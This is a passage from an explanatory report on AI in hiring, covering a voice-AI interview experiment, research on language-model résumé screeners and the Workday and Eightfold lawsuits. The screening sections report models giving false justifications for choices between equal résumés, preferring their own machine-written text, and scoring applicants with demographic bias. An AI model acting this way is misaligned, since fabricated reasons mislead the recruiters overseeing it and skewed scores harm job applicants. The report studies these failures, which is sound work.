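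The paper describes the last row as a 17% increase in retention, but among people who started work, 82% were still there a month later in both groups, by the paper's counts. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says that candidates who had started were 6% more likely to stay if an AI had interviewed them, but Jabarian and Henkel calculated that figure for everyone who had accepted an offer, including people who never started. The AI interviews therefore gave the firm more employees from the same pool, and these employees stayed about as long as the others. This is still a gain, because recruiters who had merely lowered their standards would probably have hired people who left sooner.

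*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a revised version of the paper, adds that the productivity of the people hired did not fall.

### Why recruiters made more offers

Transcripts suggest that the AI interviewed more consistently than human recruiters. The median AI interview covered nine topics, compared with five for the median human interview. Recruiters following the same guide often ended the conversation early because an applicant did not meet a requirement. The AI also prompted more back-and-forth exchange, which was associated with a higher chance of an offer in the human interviews. However, 7% of the AI interviews broke down for technical reasons, and in 5% the applicant refused to continue talking to a machine.

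Recruiters gave slightly higher marks to AI interviews than to interviews they had held themselves, 2.01 against 1.90 on a three-point scale, because they awarded fewer of the lowest marks. They also relied less on the interview marks and more on the English test when the AI had held the interview.

Some of the increase in offers may also come from separating interviewing from judging. Recruiters judged the applicants they interviewed themselves, but when the AI conducted the interview, they judged a conversation they had taken no part in. They may be more generous towards an applicant in a recording than towards one who has just irritated them on the phone. To test this, the firm would need another group of applicants, interviewed by one recruiter and judged by a second.

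The new arrangement did not speed up hiring. In the remote interviews, successful applicants reached their first interview sooner with the AI, but then waited a median of 6.7 days for a decision, compared with 2.6 days after a human interview. The whole process took 22 days with the AI and 19 with a human interviewer.

Savings depended on wages and volume. Jabarian and Henkel put the cost of an interview in a low-wage country at roughly $2.48 with a recruiter and $1.30 with a cheap AI service, plus $10,000 to set the service up. The employer would recover that outlay after

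10,000 / (2.48 − 1.30) ≈ 8,475 interviews.

The most expensive AI service considered, at $3.03 an interview, would never pay for itself, but at the wages of a rich country it would do so after about 3,000 interviews.

PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. In August 2025, after the experiment had ended, Jabarian became the firm's unpaid chief AI economist and renewed a five-year research partnership with it. The researchers had registered their study in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards, but a replication by a team without ties to the firm would still be useful.

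### How applicants react

Among applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI. It could interview them immediately and at any hour, so many may have chosen it because it was more convenient than waiting for a recruiter. The procedure may also have nudged them towards the AI, because the AI phoned those who had not chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked them to decide. Among applicants who came to a recruitment centre, 69% chose the AI.

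Applicants who had been assigned an interviewer rated the AI and the recruiters as equally fair, though they found the AI less natural. Both groups accepted job offers at similar rates. About 3% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a person. Only 14% of those invited completed the survey, so the 6% represents about 20 people.

Applicants were much less likely to complete recorded interviews than to take part in live ones. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, 85% of applicants who only had to confirm their interest did so, 68% of those invited to a live video call with a person took part, and 40% of those asked for recorded answers completed the interview. Well-qualified applicants dropped out too, and women did so more often than men. Telling applicants that an AI would score the recording made little further difference, so the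 format seems to have put people off more than the algorithm did. In a separate survey experiment, people thought employers invited more candidates to recorded interviews, which made their own chances look worse, and they considered the process less fair.

A conversation with an AI does not always avoid this loss. In *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), about 75% of the people invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview for junior technical jobs never completed it. PSG's interviews were shorter, at 10 to 20 minutes, and led to jobs that paid well by local standards. Attitudes to the employer probably matter as well. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) surveyed 1,919 job seekers, three quarters of whom said an AI had already evaluated them. Those who doubted an employer's right to make decisions in the way described were more inclined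 to withdraw.

Letting applicants choose between an AI and a human interviewer gives employers a new signal about them. In the PSG experiment, people who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter. Jabarian and Reshidi used the experiment's data to model how employers might respond. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, they found that weaker candidates would be worse off than under random assignment if employers considered the choice, while an employer that ignored it would make more poor hires.

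### From call centres to other jobs

The experiment was unusually easy to run and interpret at PSG because thousands of people applied every week for similar jobs, and the firm learned within weeks whether a new employee had stayed. A smaller employer could not repeat it, because an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in one-month retention requires nearly 12,000 applicants in each group.

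Like the company in Cowgill's experiment, PSG had no fixed number of places to fill, so a more thorough interview could turn a rejection into a hire. An employer with ten vacancies will hire ten people however it conducts the interviews, so it benefits only if the AI helps it choose better ones. Retention was equal among the people who started work at PSG, which gives no sign of better choices. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that voice AI is for now probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles.

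Aka and colleagues offer some evidence on more skilled work. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview, and the software produced a report rating their skills. Some recruiters saw this report along with the résumé, while others saw only the résumé and an automated résumé score. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone shortlisted, without knowing which recruiters had picked whom, and passed 46% of those chosen with the report and 29% of the rest. The report seems to have helped recruiters check applicants' claims about their skills. In the second experiment, about a fifth of the people who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency.

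With a standard error of 8.5 percentage points, however, the true advantage could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 points. Two of the four researchers worked for the vendor, and the study has no data on how anyone performed after being hired. The AI here also scored the candidates, so the employer again has to ask whether its ratings are valid. An independent expert checked 60 of the interviews and agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether a candidate had any proficiency in a skill. That is much simpler to judge than conscientiousness.

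Keeping the decision with a person does not solve D.K.'s problem either. A voice agent relies on speech recognition throughout a telephone interview, because it has to process each answer before it can continue. If speech recognition fails, the recruiter receives a record of a confused conversation and may blame the applicant. Jabarian and Henkel do not report results for applicants with speech or hearing impairments, and an average over 40,000 interviews would not show how those applicants fared.

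## Language models as résumé screeners

PSG used a language model to conduct telephone interviews and left the decision to a recruiter. Employers can also use a language model to read résumés and decide who gets an interview. The software sends the model a written instruction, called a prompt, along with the job description and one applicant's résumé. The prompt might tell the model to act as a recruiter and rate the applicant from 0 to 100. The model returns a score, often with a short justification, and the software ranks the applicants. An employer can also ask for a yes or no, or give the model two résumés and ask which applicant is better.

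An employer needs no records of its own to screen résumés with a general language model. Amazon's team used ten years of résumés, and the insurer in the earlier sections needed a label for every agent in its data. A general model has already learned how people describe jobs and careers from an enormous amount of text, so it can score applicants for a post that nobody has held. Unlike models trained on an employer's past decisions, it also does not learn to imitate one company's recruiters.

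The employer still needs performance records to validate the model. The job description also replaces the job analysis, so if it asks for a degree that the job does not require, the model will probably mark down everyone without one.

### Picking the better-qualified applicant

A screener should at least notice when one applicant has more of the listed qualifications than another. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested this with 186 job descriptions. They had language models write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications for a job. They then made stronger versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications, and weaker versions by deleting one to three required qualifications. Nine models compared the résumés in pairs and could choose one or decline to choose.

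When the résumés differed by a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better résumé in 90% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini in about 55%. When they differed by three, the figures were 99% and about 92%. Most errors were refusals to choose. Only Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, picked the weaker applicant more often than it wrongly declined to choose. On real résumés from a Reddit forum, the share of correct choices was nine percentage points lower on average.

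Castleman and colleagues call this share "criterion validity", but their criterion is the list of qualifications in the job advertisement. Their figures are therefore not comparable with the validity coefficients in the benchmark table, which concern job performance.

The team also showed the models pairs of equally qualified applicants, for which the correct answer was to decline to choose. Some models chose anyway and gave a false reason, such as better formatting when the two résumés were formatted similarly. A recruiter therefore cannot assume that a model's written justification had anything to do with its score, so such justifications may not solve the problem Cappelli raised about scores that nobody can explain.

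### Scoring the same applicant twice

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates in 17 occupations and presented each one's qualifications in five ways. One résumé used bullet points, one added repetitive summaries, one used paragraphs, one had the polish of AI-written prose, and one imitated the damage that occurs when software extracts text from a document. Six small open models scored every résumé separately. Changing the presentation changed which of two candidates scored higher in 29% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model.

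These figures probably overstate the problem. A fifth of the comparisons involved equally qualified candidates, and the researchers counted a tie that became a one-point lead as a change. Some changes also corrected a mistake. Larger models may be more consistent. Still, for one of the models, damaged layout changed 47% of results and AI polishing changed 40%, so an applicant could lose an interview because of a résumé template.

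Scores can also vary when the résumé stays the same. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) ran several well-known chatbots three times on the same résumés. Agreement between runs was good or excellent for most of the chatbots, but poor for one version of Grok and one of Le Chat. In several cases the order of the applicants was more stable than their scores, which makes a fixed cut-off riskier than a ranking.

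An employer can reduce this random variation by averaging. If two runs correlate at only 0.5, the average of four runs has a reliability of

(4 × 0.5) / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8.

Averaging does not help with presentation, because all four runs read the same résumé in the same layout.

### Race and gender

Studies of language models have found bias in different directions. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and shows that results already conflicted in 2024, when models favoured White over Hispanic applicants in one study and marked men down in another.

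In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name, and asked whether to invite each person to a telephone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose White names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found within large American employers. The 13 newer models either had no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested on gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. The sample contains only one model from 2023, so the study is weak evidence about that generation.

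Castleman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they made models choose between equally qualified applicants. The models picked White men least often, although GPT-5 picked each group almost equally often. When one applicant was better qualified, the models mistakenly picked weaker applicants from every group at about the same rate. Demographics therefore seem to have affected the models' choices mainly when applicants were equally qualified.

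Two other studies found the opposite. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five models estimate a salary for each version. Every model's estimates were 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open models with differently worded job advertisements. Assertive, stereotypically masculine wording lowered women's scores, and wording that hinted at exclusion lowered non-White applicants' scores. The second effect was large, at 0.65 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 means every score in one group is higher than every score in the other.

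The methods explain much of the disagreement.

| Study | How the model learns the applicant's group | What the model produces | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Yes or no to a telephone screen | Black and female names, or neither group, in models since 2024 |
| Castleman and colleagues | Name, or an award or association | A choice between equally qualified people | Mostly women and Black applicants |
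| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording | A salary estimate | Men |
| *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* | An explicit label | A recommendation score | Men and White applicants, when the advertisement uses loaded wording |

A salary estimate is partly a prediction about a labour market in which women earn less, so a model could give a woman a lower figure and still pick her for an interview. Keita and colleagues' male and female versions also differed in more than the name, since the man might be a "technical lead" and the woman a "people manager". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the team varied the descriptions and the identity details separately. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while a man's name, title and pronouns did so in only four. In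 *Linguistic Triggers*, the gaps came mainly from the explicit label, which few real résumés carry.

Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

A gap of three percentage points in selection rates puts the impact ratio below 0.8 only if the favoured group's rate is under 15% (0.03/0.2). Employers with hundreds of applicants per post often select a smaller share than that. But these experiments don't measure adverse impact among real applicants, because real groups also differ in experience, education and writing.

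### A preference for machine-written text

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés from before language models were widespread and had several models rewrite the summary at the top. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original. After the researchers adjusted for length, tone and other features of the writing, five larger models still preferred their own version by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap, which means it would pick its own summary about 91 times out of 100. The three models that the team compared with human raters often chose their own text even when the raters preferred the original.

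Preferences between one model's text and another's were weaker and less consistent. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. An applicant may therefore gain more from using any capable model than from guessing which one the employer uses.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five people, each with a human-written and a machine-written summary, and the model filled four interview places. The machine-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to get a place, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. In the main experiment, the models were given only the summaries, without a job description or work history, so the effect is probably smaller when a model reads the whole application. The models tested were from the GPT-4o generation.

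Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's preference from 82 points to 61, and Llama 3.3's from 79 to 30. Adding two very small models and taking the panel's majority vote reduced GPT-4o's to 30. But replacing the small models with two coin tosses would have cut the preference to 41, so the second remedy is less impressive than it looks. Coin tosses would also overrule many good decisions, and Xu and colleagues report the panel's bias but not its accuracy.

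### What a well-written application used to show

Applicants' use of AI also affects employers that have people read the applications. A tailored cover letter used to be what economists call a costly signal, because it took time to write and people who were serious about a job and able to do it were more willing to spend that time.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short online jobs and attach a written proposal. The study covered 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to grade the proposals on nine questions, such as whether the writer understood the task, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18. The data also included how long many applicants spent on a proposal and whether they used the AI writing tool that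 the site introduced in April 2023.

On a freelance job site before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs worth $30 to $250. By 2024, the same increase in score was worth about $15. Proposals written with the site's AI tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals in the earlier period. Workers who spent longer on a proposal used to get higher scores, but among users of the tool, those who spent longer got lower scores. Time spent still predicted whether a worker would finish the job with a five-star rating, but employers could not see how long a worker had spent.

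Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market before ChatGPT, then removed the written signal to estimate the effect of losing it. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers lost almost nothing, because they paid less for the weaker workers. The simulation assumes that employers learn nothing from proposals, so it doesn't measure what has happened so far.

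Employers on the site changed how they chose workers after the writing tool appeared. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined 5.8 million bids from January to September 2023 and found that the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and by more among experienced employers. The correlation between replies and a worker's reputation score, which reflects past work on the site, rose by 22%. Relying more on reputation protects employers from polished text but makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, pay or job completion, though they had only five months of data after the launch.

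Employers can also check what applicants claim, for instance with AI interviews like those that Aka and colleagues studied.

### Do the scores predict performance?

No published study appears to have scored résumés with a current language model and then tracked how those hired did in the job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, reports job starts and retention for PSG's voice interviews, but recruiters made the decisions there. Castleman and colleagues note that earlier studies of résumé-screening accuracy compared models with human ratings or lists of who was hired, not with job performance.

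It is also unclear how much any reader can learn from a résumé. *Resumes for Selection* (2025) compared recruiters' ratings of 40 nurses and 204 salespeople with their later performance and turnover, and its subtitle refers to "little evidence of criterion validity". In the benchmark table, years of experience has a validity of only 0.07. Biographical questionnaires reach 0.38, so facts about a person's past can be useful, but employers collect the questionnaire answers in a standard form and weight them using performance data.

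Galdin and Silbert provide the closest evidence, because they used a language model to grade applications against job posts. Among 8,185 workers hired before ChatGPT, the grade accounted for 1.3% of the variation in who finished with five stars, a correlation of about 0.11. Among 1,659 workers hired in 2024, the correlation was practically zero. These were short proposals for small jobs, and the grade measured tailoring more than skill. Range restriction may also have lowered the correlation, since the researchers had outcomes only for people who were hired. But a screener that rewards a close match between application and advertisement may also predict performance poorly.

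### Why validation evidence expires

A predictive study would give a vendor better evidence, but it would take a year or more, and by then the vendor might no longer be selling the version it had tested. The newest OpenAI model in Castleman and colleagues' February 2026 paper was GPT-5. By November, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) was using GPT-5.6 to write its test résumés.

Switching to a new model can change which applicants pass and how many. In Gao and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 gave résumés higher average marks than GPT-5.2. If a vendor switched from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and the employer kept the same cut-off, the employer would probably reject more people, even if the applicants were just as good.

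Editing the prompt can have similar effects. When Chen and Xiao put their request to Llama 3.1 in the chat format the model was trained on, the share of pairs it ranked correctly rose from 62% to 78%. Varshney and Ganuthula (2025), in *Signal or Noise?*, varied the description of the employer and found significant differences in average scores in four of eight cases. But Castleman and colleagues got similar results from three prompts, so an employer has to test an edit to know whether it will change the results.

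Evidence that a screener works can become outdated even if the vendor changes nothing. Galdin and Silbert used the same grading model and questions throughout, but the grades stopped predicting job completion because applicants had changed how they wrote.

### What re-testing would require

An employer first needs a record of the exact model version, prompt and settings behind every score, and a contract that requires the vendor to announce changes. It can then keep a fixed set of past applications and score them with both the old and new versions. This shows how many applicants would move above or below the cut-off and how each group's selection rate would change. Scoring each application several times with each version shows how much of the difference is random. *Can AI Judge You?* scored each of 210 résumés 20 times with each of four models. It starts from the assumption that a résumé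 with every required qualification should at least reach the shortlist, which would also make a good minimum check.

Tests with matched names are inexpensive to repeat. If about 6% of pairs get different answers, as they did with GPT-3.5-turbo, an employer needs roughly 1,100 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point gap.

Validity is much harder to carry over. Suppose that the old version had a validity coefficient of 0.30 and that the new version's scores correlate with the old ones at 0.90. The new coefficient could lie anywhere in the range

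0.90 × 0.30 ± √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.30²)),

which runs from about −0.15 to 0.69. The extremes are unlikely, and the coefficient would be 0.27 if the differences between the versions had nothing to do with performance. But only performance data can establish that. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the range would be 0.16 to 0.43.

An employer that has kept the original applications and performance records of the people it hired can run the new version on the old résumés in a day instead of waiting another year. It can then calculate the coefficient directly, though only for people who were hired. It would again need about 500 people in one job for a reasonably precise estimate, and they would have to be recent hires, since fewer applicants used AI in the past.

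## Mobley v. Workday: who answers for a vendor's software

Rejected applicants who suspect that screening software is biased start without the employer's records or the vendor's cooperation, both of which an employer needs to re-test the software. A group of rejected applicants is suing Workday, a Californian company whose platform collects and screens job applications for employers. *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in San Francisco in 2023, is the first proposed class action to broadly target the algorithms behind such software, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The applicants have to show that a software company can be liable for other companies' hiring, and then that Workday's software put them at a disadvantage.

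### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises his account. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and every employer rejected him. The insurer Unum rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements, he says, matched those of the contract job he was already doing there. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability.

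A long run of rejections is weak evidence of bias. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, according to a Workday witness whose testimony the plaintiffs cite. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If an applicant had a 3% chance at each job and the decisions were independent, 100 rejections in a row would happen about one time in 20 without any bias. The timing of the rejection, in the middle of the night, suggests that a program sent it, but the program may have been applying a rule the employer wrote, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence.

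### When a vendor is an employer's agent

The federal discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not alleged that it finds workers for its customers. But the laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that these words only make employers responsible for what their agents do. Lin held that an agent is itself liable if an employer has handed it a traditional employer's function, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program carries it out.

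She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers who use the tool without knowing this have not discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor cannot be liable either, nobody can.

Lin also said that a company that makes spreadsheet software would not be an employer's agent just because the employer used it to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the older ones. Workday's liability therefore depends on whether its software plays a part in the hiring decision or only carries out the employer's instructions.

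Lin rejected the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose, but she let the case proceed on disparate impact, which covers neutral practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group and that the job does not justify. She had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so she decided only that a vendor can be liable. Other courts are free to disagree. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley at this stage, citing guidance that it later deleted. The federal government has since retreated from disparate-impact enforcement.

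State law has become more important as a result. In March 2026 Lin dismissed the plaintiffs' claims under California's employment law, according to MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026), but in June she allowed a rewritten version. Workday had objected that many of the applicants and jobs were outside California. Lin answered that the company had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. HR Dive reported that Workday did not dispute that it designs and operates the tools there.

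The June ruling also affects what the plaintiffs have to prove. Workday wanted its liability to depend on its customers' liability, but Lin held that an agent is directly liable under California law for its own part in hiring, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also let one plaintiff, who has had asthma and cancer, argue that the software picks up signs of illness such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

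### Three features and their switches

The plaintiffs are challenging three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the application, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight also measures how well an application fits the job. Fetch searches for people who might suit an open job, including past applicants, and suggests them to recruiters. Workday gained Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024.

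Each customer decides whether to switch these features on and how to use them. Suppose Candidate Skills Match rates 40% of younger applicants and 30% of older ones "strong", and 70% of younger applicants and 66% of older ones at least "good". An employer that interviews only the "strong" group has an impact ratio of 0.75 for older applicants, below the four-fifths threshold. One that also interviews the "good" group has a ratio of 0.94. A third employer might display the ratings but ignore them, and a fourth might never have switched the feature on, but all four could send rejection emails that look the same.

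Fetch is even harder to detect from outside, because a past applicant it doesn't suggest for a new job never receives a rejection and probably never hears about the job.

### Who joined the age claim

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must sign up to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and either the employer must have received that result or Workday must have rejected the application automatically. Lin left the two sides to work out which scores count as a recommendation.

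This first stage required only plausible allegations and a few supporting statements, and all it did was let the plaintiffs notify other applicants. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, so hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold the notice.

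Rocha (2026), in *Workday Collective Action Lawsuit*, reposted the heading of the notice, which was addressed to everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through the platform since September 2020. That group is much larger than the one the AI scored. Applicants cannot see which features an employer has switched on, so many probably joined without knowing whether they qualified. By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had signed up.

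The age claim could also fail on a point of law. Workday argues that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants, as opposed to employees, sue over disparate impact. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported that in July 2026 Lin refused to let the company appeal that question immediately. Workday can raise it again after a final judgment.

### The argument over suing together

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the suit as a class action. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) summarises the motion from a Reuters report. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, so that it learns to prefer applicants who resemble current staff. Workday denies this. The plaintiffs also argue that rejections within hours raise doubts about whether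 anyone read the applications, and that "Morehouse" on Mobley's résumé could have indicated his race.

In 2025 Lin provisionally accepted the applicants' argument for suing together, which is that they were all subject to the same practice, scoring by Workday's AI. Whether that practice disadvantages older people has the same answer for the whole group, even if some employers relied on the scores more than others. To win an order stopping the practice, each applicant does not have to show that they would have got the job, because the injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Applicants who want damages may have to show more about their own qualifications.

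Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes the class action, and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that recruiters at hundreds of employers decided whom to reject. It says a court would therefore have to examine, job by job, whether an employer had delegated anything to the software. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the plaintiffs' data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

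Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools "do not make hiring decisions", which is hard to reconcile with its website's advertisement of "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Lin has also said that software can take part in a decision without making the final choice. If a recruiter with 2,000 applications opens only those rated "strong", the recruiter formally makes every decision, but the rating determines which applicants the recruiter considers.

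Workday's point about the missing evidence is much stronger, because the second stage of a collective action requires proof and the plaintiffs apparently cannot yet compare older and younger applicants' scores.

Workday also notes that the people who joined describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. We can learn very little from this, because most applications fail at any employer and people who join such a lawsuit are likely to have been rejected often. A useful comparison would need the success rates of all applicants, including those who were hired and had no reason to sue.

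Even with complete data, the plaintiffs would have to be careful about combining employers. At pymetrics, pooling hid disparities, but it can also create one:

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 180 of 300 pass | 60 of 100 pass | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 pass | 60 of 300 pass | 1.00 |
| Both pooled | 200 of 400 pass | 120 of 400 pass | 0.60 |

Neither employer treats the age groups differently. The pooled gap appears because more older people applied to the employer that rejects most applicants. A fair test would compare people who applied for the same job and then combine those comparisons. This would address part of Workday's objection, because differences between employers would no longer distort the result. It would not show how much weight each recruiter gave the scores.

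Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, each member will have to sue alone, and few could afford the experts and data analysis that such a claim requires.

### Evidence in two sets of hands

To win, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity. If they succeed, the dispute will probably turn to whether the scores have anything to do with the job. The records they need are divided:

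| Question | Records needed | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Did the AI score this applicant? | The employer's settings and the stored score | Workday, though it needs the customer's consent to look up a score |
| Do older applicants score lower? | Scores matched with ages or graduation years | Workday stores applicants' data, but its customers own them |
| Did the scores affect who got interviews? | Recruiters' cut-offs and decisions | The employers |
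| Do the scores predict performance? | Performance records of the people hired | The employers |

In 2025 Lin expected customers' ownership of the applicant data to be a manageable problem, because Workday's contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data except under a court order, and graduation years could stand in for missing ages. But on 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data. A company has to produce only records it controls, and under the contract the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content, as CDF Labor Law (2026) reported. Customers could also go to court to block disclosure, according to Favro in *AI Governance*. When the plaintiffs asked the employers for the data, some replied that the plaintiffs should get it from Workday.

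The plaintiffs' lawyers share the blame for the gap. They received Workday's customer list in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any employers three months later. Lin wrote in the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) that the evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

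Workday tests its tools for bias, but Beeler ruled that the test data were privileged because the company's lawyers had selected the data, used the results to give legal advice and restricted access to them. She also held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning the testing in a public fact sheet. The company can therefore tell the press that it tests rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups" while keeping the results from the people who say they were harmed. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise other companies to put lawyers in charge of their bias tests so that the results can be privileged. This protection may encourage companies to look for problems they would otherwise avoid finding, but customers and applicants will learn little from the results.

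Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because Workday hires with the same tools. The reports may show what Workday knew about disparities, but data on one company's workforce cannot show how the tools affected applicants at hundreds of others.

The best available test may be to compare employers before and after they turned a feature on, much as *Discretion in Hiring* did with a job test. If older applicants' chances fell relative to younger applicants' after employers turned on Candidate Skills Match, but did not fall at similar employers without it, the feature would be the likely cause. Workday can see which customers have enabled its AI features, but the analysis also needs the dates they did so, applicants' ages and recruiters' decisions. A single employer could rarely detect a modest effect in its own data.

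Customers could make such a test possible with contracts that require the vendor to keep the scores and settings needed for re-testing, store applicants' ages where recruiters cannot see them, and let an independent analyst combine results across customers. Vendors and employers might both hesitate, since these records could help someone sue them. But without the records, an employer would struggle to show that the software had treated its applicants fairly.

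### Treating a score like a credit report

*Kistler v. Eightfold*, which two job seekers filed in a California state court in January 2026, does not require proof of a disparity. Eightfold sells software that scores how well applicants match a job. The plaintiffs argue that its scores are consumer reports, like the background checks covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Under that law, an employer must notify applicants and get their permission before obtaining a report. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy, and they can dispute errors with the company that compiled it. The plaintiffs say they had none of these protections. Eightfold has responded that it does not scrape social media and that its data come from candidates or its customers.

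The plaintiffs' theory may depend largely on whether Eightfold compiles files on people, as a credit bureau does, or only processes each employer's own applications. If the theory succeeds, applicants will at least find out that software has scored them. Most of the 15,000 people in the Workday case apparently cannot show this. Applicants could also correct a wrong job title or add a missing qualification. But an applicant whose data were accurate would have little to dispute, even if the score predicted nothing.

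## Federal validation standards in the United States

If a rejected applicant shows that screening software disproportionately excludes one race or sex, the employer can still defend the software as related to the job. Employers in the United States have used the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to prepare that defence since 1978. The federal government now considers the Guidelines unconstitutional and is withdrawing them, but the law that makes the defence necessary is still in force.

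### What the Guidelines require

The Guidelines grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and the Supreme Court held that it forbids such requirements even when the employer does not intend to discriminate. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Justice and Labor Departments and the Civil Service Commission jointly adopted the Guidelines.

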